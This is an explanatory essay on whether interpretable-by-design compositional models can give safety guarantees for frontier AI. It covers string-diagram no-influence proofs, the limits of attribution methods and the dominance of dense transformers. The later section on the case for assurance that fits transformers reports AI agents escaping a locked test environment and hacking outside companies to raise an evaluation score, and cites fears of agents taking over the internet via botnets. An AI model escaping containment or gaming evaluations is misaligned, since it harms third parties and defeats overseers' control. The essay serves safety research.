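# Whether interpretable-by-design compositional models can provide safety assurance for frontier-scale AI

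## Diagrams, influence and assurance

Interpretability research tries to explain, in terms people can follow, how machine-learning models arrive at their outputs. This is difficult because a neural network learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules that someone wrote down. A developer who can see every one of the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) may still be unable to explain a given answer. In *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, a paper on explainable AI, Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) distinguish between models whose parameters outsiders cannot see and models that remain obscure even to someone who can see all the parameters. They call the second problem "opacity", and it is the one that companies building the largest models face.

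One proposed remedy is to build the model as an explicit diagram of parts, so that anyone can check which inputs have a route to which outputs. A guarantee that an input can never change an output provides stronger safety assurance than a long record of tests in which it did not. However, this approach may not scale to frontier AI systems, the general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day. These mostly use the transformer architecture, in which almost everything connects to almost everything else.

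### String diagrams

A string diagram is a formal drawing of a model in which wires stand for variables and boxes stand for the processes that act on them. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) traces the notation to physics, where Penrose introduced diagrams for tensor calculations in 1971. Researchers have since drawn convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers in the same style.

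Suppose a bank has a model with three inputs (a customer's debts, income and postcode) and two outputs (a credit limit and the branch that will handle the account). As a single box, with three wires entering at the bottom and two leaving at the top, the drawing gives no information about the inside. Opening the box might give this:

```
   credit limit          branch
        |                  |
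   +---------+        +---------+
   |  score  |        |  route  |
   +---------+        +---------+
    |       |          |       |
    |       +----*-----+       |
    |            |             |
  debts        income       postcode
```

Both boxes take income as an input, so its wire splits at the star, which copies the value. Debts go only to "score" and the postcode only to "route". A diagram consists of its boxes and the connections between them, so the position of the boxes on the page doesn't matter. *Categorical Quantum Mechanics I* (2015) sets out this convention for physical processes of every kind.

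These diagrams are formal mathematical objects. Their rules come from category theory, the mathematics of how processes combine, and in particular from symmetric monoidal categories, in which processes can run one after another or side by side. According to a theorem in *String Diagrams for Quantum Foundations, Computing and Natural Language Processing* (2026), two processes are provably equal from the axioms of such a category if and only if the same diagram can express both. Redrawing a diagram by the rules can therefore count as a step in a proof.

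The diagram shows how the boxes are wired together but not what each one computes. The "Score" box could hold a two-line formula or a neural network with a million weights, and the diagram would look the same. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, call the wiring syntax and the behaviour semantics. Like Tull and colleagues, they define a compositional model as a diagram together with a structure-preserving map that assigns a function, matrix or probability distribution to every box.

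Any neural network can be drawn as a string diagram, neuron by neuron, but the diagram is enormous and most of its boxes mean nothing to people. Tull and colleagues therefore treat meaning as something that people add to the diagram: a name for a wire ("brightness"), and perhaps a reading of its values (0 for dark, 1 for bright). A model is compositionally interpretable if every part of its diagram has a meaning to people. Decision trees and linear regressions usually qualify, and so do causal models whose variables have a clear meaning. This property is separate from the guarantee about paths. An auditor does not need to understand the inside of "score" to see that the postcode wire never reaches the credit limit, provided that the labels on the outer wires are right.

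### What "no influence" means

A no-influence claim is the statement that changing a given input or component can never change a given output. For a deterministic function the definition is short. Let f(a, b) = (c, d), and write f₁ for the part of f that computes c. Then b has no influence on c when

f₁(a, b) = f₁(a, b′) for every a, b and b′.

Equivalently, c = g(a) for some function g of a alone. The function f(a, b) = (2a, a + b) meets the condition because b affects d but not c. For probabilistic models, the corresponding condition is that the probability distribution of c given a is the same for every b. The claim is false if even one change in b alters c for even one value of a.

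People can have quite different grounds for believing such a claim.

**Structural no-influence** holds when the diagram has no path from one variable to another, whatever the weights are. In the bank's model, no path leads from the postcode to the credit limit, so a short diagrammatic proof guarantees that the postcode cannot influence the limit. This guarantee holds however often the bank retrains "score", as long as nobody adds a wire.

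**Functional no-influence** holds when a path connects an input to an output but, with the particular trained weights, the input has no effect on the output. For example, a tiny network might have inputs a and b, two internal values, h₁ = a + b and h₂ = b, and the output c = h₁ − h₂. Two paths run from b to c, but their effects cancel and c = a. Proving this requires the weights, and the proof holds only for those weights. If further training moves the weight on h₂ from −1 to −0.99, the output becomes a + 0.01b, so b now influences c.

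**Observed no-influence** is the finding that no effect appeared in the cases tested. For example, a program might return c = a for every b except one secret number, for which it returns zero. If b is a 32-bit integer, a tester who tries 10,000 of its 2³² possible values at random has about 1 chance in 430,000 of hitting the exception. The tester will almost certainly report no effect, which is true of the values tried but not guaranteed for the rest.

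All of this concerns the model, not the world. People in richer districts tend to earn more, so average credit limits may well differ between postcodes even though the diagram has no path from postcode to limit. Tull and colleagues regard confusing a model's structure with the world's as a common source of misuse.

### How a transformer works

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector called its embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the length of these vectors as hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing an attention block followed by an MLP block. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 96 layers.

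Attention heads move information between token positions. In the unfinished sentence "The secretaries near the cars", the next word should be "have", not "has". A head working at the last position can put a large weight on "secretaries" and carry forward the information that the subject is plural. For position i, the head computes a weighted sum Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is a vector computed from position j. The weights Aᵢⱼ depend on the text, so the amount that one position contributes to another changes from sentence to sentence.

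The multilayer perceptron (MLP) block works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of values, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to them, and compresses the result to the original length. Elhage and colleagues say there are typically four neurons per dimension of the vector.

What holds the design together is the residual stream, the running vector at each token position from which every layer reads and to which it adds its result. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write it as a running sum:

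r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾, with r⁽⁰⁾ = e.

Here e is the embedding, a⁽ⁱ⁾ is what the attention block of layer i adds, and m⁽ⁱ⁾ is what the MLP block adds. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the stream into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the probabilities for the next token. A transformer's diagram has so few missing paths because the stream is a shared channel, which does no processing of its own.

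A component is any internal part of a network, such as an attention head, a neuron or, in some architectures, an expert module. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use as a test bed, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers. Large language models are usually dense transformers, in which almost all weights are nonzero. Weight sparsity means that most weights are exactly zero, so each component connects to few others.

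### Circuits, ablation and attribution

Researchers often study a trained network by looking for a circuit, a subset of its components that they claim produces a particular behaviour. They test the claim by ablation, also called patching, in which they replace a component's activation (its value on a given input) with a fixed or sampled value and check whether the output changes. The replacement may be the component's average over a dataset or a value from a second run of the model on an altered prompt. *MechRL* (2026), a study of automated circuit search in GPT-2 small, uses the latter.

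Arora and colleagues give a clear example. Their task is verb agreement: after "The parents", the model should give "are" a higher logit than "is". They pick out the neurons that seem to matter, replace all the others with their averages, and measure how much of the gap between the two logits survives. The score is called faithfulness, which in general means how closely a circuit or explanation reproduces what the full model does:

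faithfulness = (gap with the circuit alone − gap with everything ablated) / (gap in the full model − gap with everything ablated).

If the full model has a gap of 4, the fully ablated model a gap of 0 and the circuit a gap of 3.6, faithfulness is 0.9. Completeness is the same measure calculated with the circuit ablated and the rest of the model kept. Its ideal value is 0, because ablating a perfect circuit removes all of the behaviour. Arora and colleagues reached nearly perfect values on both measures with about 200 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

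That is a striking result for a model with eight billion weights, but it rests on 40 held-out pairs of sentences for each of four simple templates. It supports only the claim that the remaining neurons had no observed influence on sentences of that type. Faithfulness is also usually an average, and a good average can hide failures on individual inputs, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). To be useful, a circuit must be small as well as faithful, because the whole network, treated as a circuit, scores a perfect 1 under the definition in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026).

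Another weakness of ablation is that averages and transplanted values can put the network into states that no real input would produce, and its behaviour in those states may reveal little about how it normally works. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) lists this as a known drawback of mean ablation, and requires an interpretation's faithfulness to be validated before any safety guarantee is drawn from it.

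Post-hoc attribution is a looser tool that scores, after training, how much each input or component contributed to an output. LIME, for example, fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour near one input and reports the coefficients. SHAP divides the output among the input features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Other methods use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as one input changes slightly.

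A variable can have a gradient score of zero at one input and still influence the output. For example, let c = a + max(0, b − 10). At b = 3 the gradient of c with respect to b is zero, so a gradient method will assign b a contribution of zero. Yet raising b to 12 increases c by 2. The score is correct near b = 3, but a claim that b has no influence must hold for all inputs.

### Safety cases, and the difference between "never" and "rarely"

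A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965. Industries from car-making to health care adopted it later. Interest in safety cases for frontier AI has grown since 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written them into their safety frameworks.

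*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into an objective (that the system is safe enough), an argument, evidence to support the argument, and a scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds. The objective has to concern outcomes. Following a design standard or running the best available tests may serve as evidence, but neither can replace the conclusion that the system is safe enough.

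Many claims in a safety case state or imply that something rarely happens, and testing can support these claims. If a model fails with probability p on each use, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so 10,000 tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. That may be enough for an internal tool, but a service that answers 100 million requests a day would fail about 30,000 times a day at that rate. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is not true when an attacker searches for inputs that make the model fail.

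Testing can establish that a model never behaves in a certain way only if the tests cover every possible input, and a language model has too many possible inputs for that. Such a claim therefore needs an argument that covers all inputs at once, based on either how the model's components are connected or its weights.

Engineers in older industries already rely on design as well as tests. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is fit to fly because of decisions made throughout its development to reduce the chance of harm, and not merely because it flew safely in trials. They criticise much current work on frontier AI for basing the safety case on the developer not having found problems at deployment. They recommend attending to risk over the system's whole life, which is broader than proving something about the paths in a diagram. A safety case can be sound without proving that a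 particular failure can never happen.

Researchers disagree about how far to pursue guarantees of that strength and in which models. Tull and colleagues want developers to build models from explicit, meaningful diagrams, at least where the stakes justify the effort, so that the design itself provides the guarantees. Other researchers would seek assurance for the dense transformers that already exist. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute, for instance, have sketched safety cases based on a model's inability to carry out cyberattacks or on the controls that surround it, neither of which requires a readable diagram. A third group hopes to recover structure inside large models after training. Elhage and colleagues compare this work to turning a compiled program back into source code, and Gauderis and colleagues propose to do it by rewriting a network's diagram into simpler parts without changing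 the network's behaviour.

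## The case for models built from explicit diagrams

Tull and colleagues make the fullest case for building models from explicit diagrams. They work at Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company. As its *Compositional Intelligence* sets out, the company also expects such models to train more efficiently and generalise better. Tull and colleagues' argument about guarantees does not depend on these expected benefits, because it rests on a short proof that anyone can carry out on a diagram.

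### Structure, semantics and interpretation

Tull and colleagues define the structure of a compositional model as its diagram, together with any equations the boxes must satisfy and every other diagram that can be built from the same parts. One structure can have several semantics. For example, the same diagram of a text can run as neural networks on an ordinary computer or as circuits on a quantum computer.

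One example model predicts how slippery the floor outside a house will be. The season goes into two boxes, one for the sprinkler and one for rainfall. Both results feed a box that computes wetness, and a last box turns wetness into slipperiness. In the implementation, the season is one of four symbols, the sprinkler is 0 or 1, and everything else is a real number. The model is about weather only once people add an interpretation, by naming the wires and boxes ("rain", "average rainfall") and deciding that 12 on the rain wire means 12 mm. The meaning of a value depends on its wire, so 0.5 could be a brightness on one wire and a size on another.

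Tull and colleagues describe an interpretation as "extra data" that may cover only some of the wires. The same kind of model can have an interpretation in one application and lack it in another. For example, a linear regression has a complete interpretation when its inputs are age and blood pressure, but almost none when they are 500 unnamed coordinates taken from a neural network. They count even an enormous rule-based model as interpretable if every variable and process in it means something, though people may need software to trace a decision. This standard is generous, since researchers usually reserve the word for models small enough to follow. A transformer still falls well short of it, because only its input words and output prediction have a ready-made meaning.

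### From a missing path to a proof

The proof relies on an operation called discarding, which throws a value away. Take a process c with inputs A and B and outputs C and D. B has no influence on C if there is some process d for which

(run c, then discard D) = (discard B, then run d on A).

For ordinary functions, this means the output depends only on a. Writing the condition with discards helps because discards obey simple rules. If all of a box's outputs are discarded, one can delete the box and discard its inputs instead. Copying a value and then discarding one copy is the same as leaving the wire alone.

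These rules are enough to prove that the postcode cannot influence the credit limit in the bank's model. An x marks a discard:

```
   limit        x              limit                       limit
     |          |                |                           |
 [ score ]  [ route ]        [ score ]    x   x          [ score ]        x
   |   |      |   |            |   |      |   |            |   |          |
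   |   +--*---+   |            |   +--*---+   |            |   +--+       |
   |      |       |            |      |       |            |      |       |
 debts  income postcode      debts  income postcode      debts  income postcode

          1                           2                           3
```

Drawing 1 shows the whole model with the branch discarded, because the question concerns only the limit. Nothing uses the output of "route" any more, so drawing 2 removes that box and discards its two inputs. One of those inputs was a copy of the income, and removing it leaves the plain wire in drawing 3. In that drawing, the postcode is discarded immediately and "score" uses only debts and income. This is the form the definition requires, with "score" as d.

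For a probabilistic model the same argument takes one line of algebra. If S gives the probability of each limit and R the probability of each branch, then

Σ S(limit | debts, income) · R(branch | income, postcode) = S(limit | debts, income),

where the sum runs over all branches. The factor R drops out because the branch probabilities add up to 1 for every income and postcode.

In a larger diagram, one repeats the deletions until every remaining box feeds the output of interest. Tull and colleagues call this "letting discards fall through". An input with no directed path to the output always ends up at a discard. No step requires looking inside a box, so the amount of work depends on the number of boxes and wires, and a computer can do it with an ordinary graph search even if every box holds a billion weights. *Towards Compositional Interpretability*, Tull, Lorenz and Clark's short preview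 of the same work, calls the results "hard constraints" on which inputs can affect an output.

The deletion rule holds only if every box is what the paper calls a channel, which for a probabilistic box means that its output probabilities add up to 1 for every input. Functions always meet this condition, but filters do not. Suppose a model tosses a fair coin u and outputs c = u and d = u + b (mod 2), where the input b is 0 or 1. No path leads from b to c, and c is a fair coin toss whatever b is. But if the operator keeps only the runs in which d = 0, then u equals b in every remaining run, so b completely determines c despite having no path to it. Anyone who wraps a model in a step that rejects some outputs and tries again therefore has to include that step in the diagram before drawing conclusions from the diagram.

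### Alice, Bob and Claire

Among the paper's compositional models of language is DisCoCirc, which represents a text as a circuit. Each person or thing in the text gets a wire, and each verb is a box on the wires of the nouns that it relates. The text "Alice hired Bob and then spoke to Claire" gives the following circuit, which runs from bottom to top:

```
  Bob         Alice        Claire
   |            |            |
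   |          [    spoke to    ]
   |            |            |
 [     hired      ]          |
   |            |            |
  Bob         Alice        Claire
```

Discarding the final states of Alice and Claire shows what Bob's final state depends on. Both outputs of "spoke to" are then discarded, so that box can be removed, leaving Claire's initial state connected only to a discard. Only "hired" remains, acting on Alice and Bob. Bob's final state therefore cannot depend on Claire's initial state, whatever functions the two boxes learn in training. Bob may well influence Claire, however, because a path runs from Bob through "hired" to Alice, and then through "spoke to" to Claire.

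Tull and colleagues caution that this guarantee suits texts that state facts in the order they happened, and that channels may be the wrong choice for other texts. In "Alice hired Bob. Earlier, she had spoken to Claire," the conversation happened first but is described second. If the circuit follows the order of the sentences, the model cannot take account of anything in the conversation that affected Bob. A proof of no influence therefore guarantees that the model will ignore some information, and the designer has to be sure that it should.

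The guarantee also applies only after a parser has turned the text into a circuit. It covers the values on Claire's wire, but not how the parser chose the wiring. The parser reads every word, including those about Claire. If a different description of Claire led it to attach a verb to different nouns, Bob's final state could change.

When a diagram has meaningful parts, people can also perform diagram surgery, replacing one part to see what changes. If the model answers yes to "Is Bob employed?", an auditor can delete "hired" or swap it for "fired" and check that the answer changes. The no-influence proof reduces the work, because the auditor can leave out Claire's side of the circuit. Rewrite explanations are more ambitious and derive an output from equations that the boxes satisfy. For example, if Bob is in the kitchen and Alice follows him, a rule that followers share the location of the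 person they follow explains why the model places Alice in the kitchen. Tull and colleagues call this their most speculative proposal. They illustrate it with toy examples and say it remains to be shown that anyone can train sufficiently rich models that satisfy such equations.

### What the guarantee is about

The discard proof uses only the connections, so every step would remain valid if someone renamed each wire in the bank's model with a random string. The auditor would then know that input q7 can never affect output z2, but couldn't use that result without knowing what q7 and z2 represent. The auditor therefore needs an interpretation only of the wires that the claim mentions.

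A diagram can guarantee that an input has no influence on the output only if no path connects them, even when every variable has a clear meaning. A linear regression that predicts the price of a house from ten named features is a standard example of an interpretable model, but all ten features have a path to the price, so the diagram cannot rule out influence from any of them. A coefficient of exactly zero would rule out a feature's influence, but that is a fact about the weights rather than the diagram.

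Tull and colleagues want both properties because their goal is explanation. A developer who wants only a no-influence guarantee can get it with less work, by leaving out some paths and labelling the outer wires correctly, without making every neuron meaningful. The labels need care, though. If the bank's staff fill in missing incomes with the average for the customer's district, the postcode affects the credit limit through the income wire, even though the diagram shows no path between them.

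### Why attribution cannot give the same guarantee

Most neural networks are fully connected, so their diagrams have no missing paths that would rule out an influence. Tull and colleagues say that a trained deep network will therefore typically have only approximate no-influence relations, not exact ones. Full connectivity doesn't prove that every influence exists, since effects can cancel, but exact cancellation would be unlikely after training. Researchers therefore tend to measure how strong each influence is, usually with attribution.

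An attribution score describes a model at a chosen input, often in comparison with a baseline such as an all-black image or the training data, but a no-influence claim covers every input. Several formal results show why neither choosing better scores nor computing them at more inputs is enough to establish a no-influence claim.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods with two properties that sound like minimum standards. A method is complete if its feature scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the slope of the output along a straight line from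 the baseline to the input.

A small example shows the problem. Take the baseline a = 0, b = 0, and compare two models at a = 5, b = 10:

f(a, b) = a

g(a, b) = a + b(b − 10)

Both models return 5. Any complete and linear method must assign 5 to a and 0 to b in both, because b(b − 10) is zero at b = 0 and b = 10. But raising b from 10 to 11 leaves f at 5 and raises g to 16, so these methods give the same scores to a model in which b has no influence and one in which it matters a great deal.

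Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version by treating the user as running a statistical test. The user sees the attribution scores and must decide, for example, whether the output is sensitive to b near a given input. A user who ignores the scores and answers "sensitive" with probability q will correctly identify a sensitive model with probability q and an insensitive one with probability 1 − q, so the two success rates add up to 1. The theorem implies that no way of using the scores can guarantee a higher total across all the models in the class. The theorem requires continuous inputs, a baseline that extends beyond the neighbourhood in question, and a class of models rich enough to contain many piecewise-linear functions. Reasonably large networks with the common ReLU activation satisfy the last condition, but linear models do not, and attribution works for them.

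This is a worst-case result, but the same paper reports that these methods also fail on average, both in theory for a family of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. As an example of the mistake in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who, in a study of clinical trials, took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. The paper recommends the blunter method of deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times with the feature changed. That answers the question better than the scores do, but it can show only that no influence was observed in those runs.

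Computing scores over all the real data does not fix the method either. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) examines the common practice of dropping features whose SHAP values are small. It constructs a function of two features that depends on feature 1, even though feature 1's score is exactly zero at every point where data can occur. The data lie on a ring, so some pairs of values never occur together. This version of SHAP draws each feature separately, so it also evaluates the model on those impossible pairs. A linear program can choose the function's values at those pairs so that the contributions to feature 1's score cancel everywhere on the ring.

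Other results show that Shapley values can be nonzero for irrelevant features even when computed exactly, so approximation error is not the cause. These results define relevance logically. A set of feature values forces a prediction if the output stays the same whatever the other features are. A feature is relevant if it appears in at least one such set from which no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee. For example, let c = 1 if a and b are both 1, and c = 0 otherwise. At a = 0, b = 1, the output is 0, and a = 0 is enough to force it, so b is irrelevant. With all four inputs equally likely, b still gets a Shapley value of 1/8 (and a gets −3/8).

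*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such mismatches exist and that a relevant feature can also get a score of exactly 0. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree in which the feature with the largest absolute score is irrelevant. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in boolean functions with any number of variables, but does not establish how common such functions are.

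A feature that is irrelevant in this sense may still influence the output. In the example, b decides the output whenever a = 1, so a positive score for b is arguably fair. Relevant features that score 0 are a bigger problem for using attribution to provide guarantees. If a rule needs every feature in it, then changing any one of them must alter the output for some setting of the others, because otherwise the rule would work without it. A feature can therefore score 0 even though it provably influences the output.

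Attribution can still disprove a claim that a feature has no influence. If the claim is true, the slope of the output with respect to that feature is zero everywhere, so the feature's Integrated Gradients score must be zero. A nonzero score, computed exactly, therefore shows that the claim is false, though a score of zero does not prove it.

Retraining a model can also change how attribution scores rank its features. Suppose that a lender's data include both salary and income tax, which carry almost the same information. Two equally accurate models may rely on different ones, so that salary ranks above tax in one model and below it in the other. A single ranking that puts one feature above the other must be wrong about one of the models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features overlap in this way, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete ("complete" means that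 it orders every pair). The proof is four lines long and has been checked by computer. The scores may reflect a real difference between the models, so the problem is less a defect in the scores than a limit on applying them after retraining, whereas a path missing from a model's diagram remains missing.

### How far the objection reaches

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, goes further and objects to explaining black boxes at all when the stakes are high. She argues that the practice perpetuates bad habits and could do catastrophic harm to society, and that developers should design interpretable models from the start. Her central argument, which Tull and colleagues quote, is that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that is right 90%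 of the time is wrong 10% of the time, which may be unacceptable in a bail or loan decision. She also criticizes saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a network's output, because they don't show how the network used those parts. The maps for two different labels, such as "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", can be practically the same.

Rudin's central argument works well against a simple model that stands in for the whole network, such as the one LIME fits, but not against a true statement about a single property. For example, the statement "b never influences c" can be exactly right even though it leaves out almost everything a network computes.

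For the same reason, some analyses of a finished model can justify saying that one variable never influences another, as design can and attribution cannot. When two paths from b to c cancel exactly, as in c = (a + b) − b, a line of algebra proves after training that b has no influence on c. Such proofs may not be practical for large networks, but nothing rules them out in principle.

The framework of Tull and colleagues can also use proofs derived from a model's weights. Any function with several outputs can be split into one function per output, each needing only the inputs that influence it. If someone proves from the weights that b does not influence c, they can redraw the model without that connection. The new diagram supports the same discard proof as one a designer drew beforehand, until further training changes the weights.

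If low attribution scores suggest that a feature hardly matters, a developer can also cut its wire from the diagram. The feature then has no influence by construction, and ordinary tests can show how much accuracy the model has lost. Attribution helps find candidates for removal, but a low score doesn't guarantee that a feature has no influence.

### Where the diagrams would come from

Useful models rarely come with diagrams of this kind. Tull and colleagues concede that compositionally interpretable models "are not easy to obtain" and suggest two approaches. One is to accept a model that only approximately behaves like an interpretable one, using methods that compare the effects of interventions on the two. This may produce good explanations, but the no-influence guarantee depends on an exact equation that an approximate match does not secure. The other is to build a model by hand for one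 use, from expert knowledge and algorithms that search for causal relations in data, when the stakes are high enough to justify the effort.

Some data already has structure, such as the named columns in a table of customer records or the grammar that a parser can find in a sentence. For many applications, though, developers want to train on unstructured data such as images or raw text, and Tull and colleagues describe learning compositional structure from such data as an unsolved problem and a "holy grail". They think it may be naive to expect a model to learn human concepts without human input. They are also sceptical about finding those concepts in a network after training. Nothing in particular makes a network use the concepts that people use, and dropout, a common technique that switches off random neurons during training, encourages it to spread information over many neurons.

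Even a good method for learning structure would leave a problem for safety assurance, because if training determines which wires exist, nobody can say beforehand which influences the finished diagram will exclude. A bank that must keep postcodes out of its credit decisions has to forbid the postcode's wire in advance. It can do this when the postcode is a named input, but not when the model reads the customer's letters, because the postcode is then part of the text and has no wire of its own.

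## The case that assurance must fit dense transformers

A bank can keep the postcode out of a credit decision by leaving out a wire. Critics answer that this does little about the worst dangers of AI, because developers do not build the most powerful systems this way. Their argument, in its strongest form, has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The gravest risks come from the most capable AI systems.
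2. Those systems are dense transformers or mixture-of-experts transformers, in which a small router sends each token to a few of many alternative MLP blocks.
3. A guarantee about a weaker model does not transfer to a more capable one.
4. Developers will not give up capability in exchange for a guarantee.
5. Assurance against the gravest risks must therefore fit the transformers that developers actually deploy.

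Events in 2026 support the premise about risk. In July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The economic damage was minimal, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that equally misaligned but more capable agents could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6–12 months such agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

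Capabilities of this kind are rising fast. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its flagship model, reports a score of 100% for Astra and 78.5% for its predecessor, though OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards of the released product. A weak model that helps to decide bail can also do serious harm, but it could not carry out the attacks that Amodei describes.

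The premise about transfer is true almost by definition, because a no-influence claim is about one particular function. If the bank lets a language model adjust each credit limit after reading the customer's letters, the postcode in a letterhead can affect the final limit. The old proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the output of "score".

The bank could instead draw the whole system as one diagram, with the language model as a single box. If that box only drafts replies to customers, and no wire leads from it back to the limit, the discard proof works whatever the model's weights are. This restricts what a capable model can reach, but doesn't explain how it works internally. The proof also depends on the diagram showing every real connection, and OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment by a route its designers had not intended.

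### The frontier record

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top spot in October 2026, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 166. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, the newer Claude Fable 5.2 leads a different composite, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with a score of 65.

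ARC-AGI-3 is a narrower test that puts a model into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scores 62.7% when it can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% when the surrounding software also preserves its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize does not claim that these scores make Astra a general intelligence that can learn anything a person can.

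No compositionally interpretable model is among the leaders on any of these measures, and there is no sign anyone has entered one. It is hard to see how most such models could take part. DisCoCirc, for example, has no obvious way to play a game or write software.

The claim that the leading models are all dense or mixture-of-experts transformers is not certain, because companies rarely describe their closed models in detail. OpenAI, for example, has not disclosed Astra's size or parameter count, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. The best evidence comes from models whose developers publish the weights. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, is a mixture-of-experts transformer with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. Open models are not far behind closed ones. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart put the best open models level with the top closed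 models of six or seven months earlier. The closed models probably have similar designs, but outsiders cannot check.

### Why dense transformers lead

One reason is hardware. AI chips are very fast at multiplying large, full matrices because they can use each number many times after fetching it from memory. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns takes about 69 billion multiplications but only about 34 million input numbers, each used 4,096 times. If nine weights in ten are zero and the rest are scattered at random, the arithmetic falls by 90%. But the chip must also store and look up the positions of the remaining weights, and it can't process them in regular blocks, so much of the potential speedup is lost. A diagram made of many small, different boxes is hard to run efficiently for similar reasons, especially if each box has to wait for the one before it.

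Another reason is that transformers can learn without anyone specifying the variables. Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* describes the general pattern. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built their own knowledge of the problem into their systems. This helped for a while, but general methods that could use more computation, mainly search and learning, eventually overtook this approach. Language models fit the pattern well. They learn by predicting the next token, so any text can serve as training material, and nobody has to define grammatical variables such as a sentence's subject or whether it is plural.

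Sutton's essay argues from history rather than proving its claim, and it counts mainly against building human concepts into a model. He notes that modern vision networks kept convolution, in which each unit reads only a small patch of the layer below. This removes most of the possible connections without requiring anyone to say what a unit means. A no-influence guarantee also requires missing connections, but the remaining ones need not have a human meaning, so the history does not show that such guarantees must reduce capability. Convolution itself guarantees little, however, because after enough layers the whole image can usually influence the output.

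Open-ended text adds another difficulty because it has no agreed list of variables. A letter to a bank may mention an illness, a strike or a cousin who has promised to help, and a list written in advance would probably miss some of these.

Users can also make any detail of a prompt relevant to the answer. Suppose someone pastes in a long document and adds, "Answer in French if the first word is a colour." A model that follows this instruction has to let the first word influence its answer. A user could write the same instruction about any other word, so any architecture that follows arbitrary instructions needs a path from every word of the prompt to the reply. This argument does not rule out other guarantees, such as that one customer's messages cannot influence the replies to another customer.

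### Rudin's claim about accuracy

Rudin rejects the assumption that an interpretable model must be less accurate, and Tull and colleagues repeat her claim that in many cases such models perform as well as the best black boxes. The claim rests mainly on structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of previous offences. Rudin says that when such data is properly prepared, much simpler classifiers often perform about as well as neural networks.

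Her best-known example is predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. COMPAS, a commercial system used in American courts, may draw on more than 130 pieces of information. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate as COMPAS.

Rudin also gives a reason to expect such results. If many different models fit the data almost equally well, one of them will often be simple enough for people to understand. This is plausible for predicting re-arrest, which depends on many things the data doesn't record. Even the best model makes many mistakes, so using a simple one sacrifices little accuracy. The argument is much weaker for writing software, where the program either works or fails and a short list of rules could not produce it. Rudin also discusses image classifiers that compare parts of a photograph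 with learned examples with little loss of accuracy, but these still rely on an ordinary neural network to process the image. Her claim is a good answer to the capability objection for bail and loan decisions, but it remains a conjecture for a general assistant.

### Giving up capability for safety

Users may consider an interpretable model worthwhile even if it is less accurate. Suppose a bank's structured model wrongly refuses 5% of good borrowers and a black box wrongly refuses 4%. With the structured model, the bank would lose 100 more good customers in every 10,000, but it could prove to a regulator that postcodes play no part in the decision. Some banks would accept that trade-off, and a regulator could require it. Such choices make lending safer, but they do nothing about a hacking agent that another company has already built.

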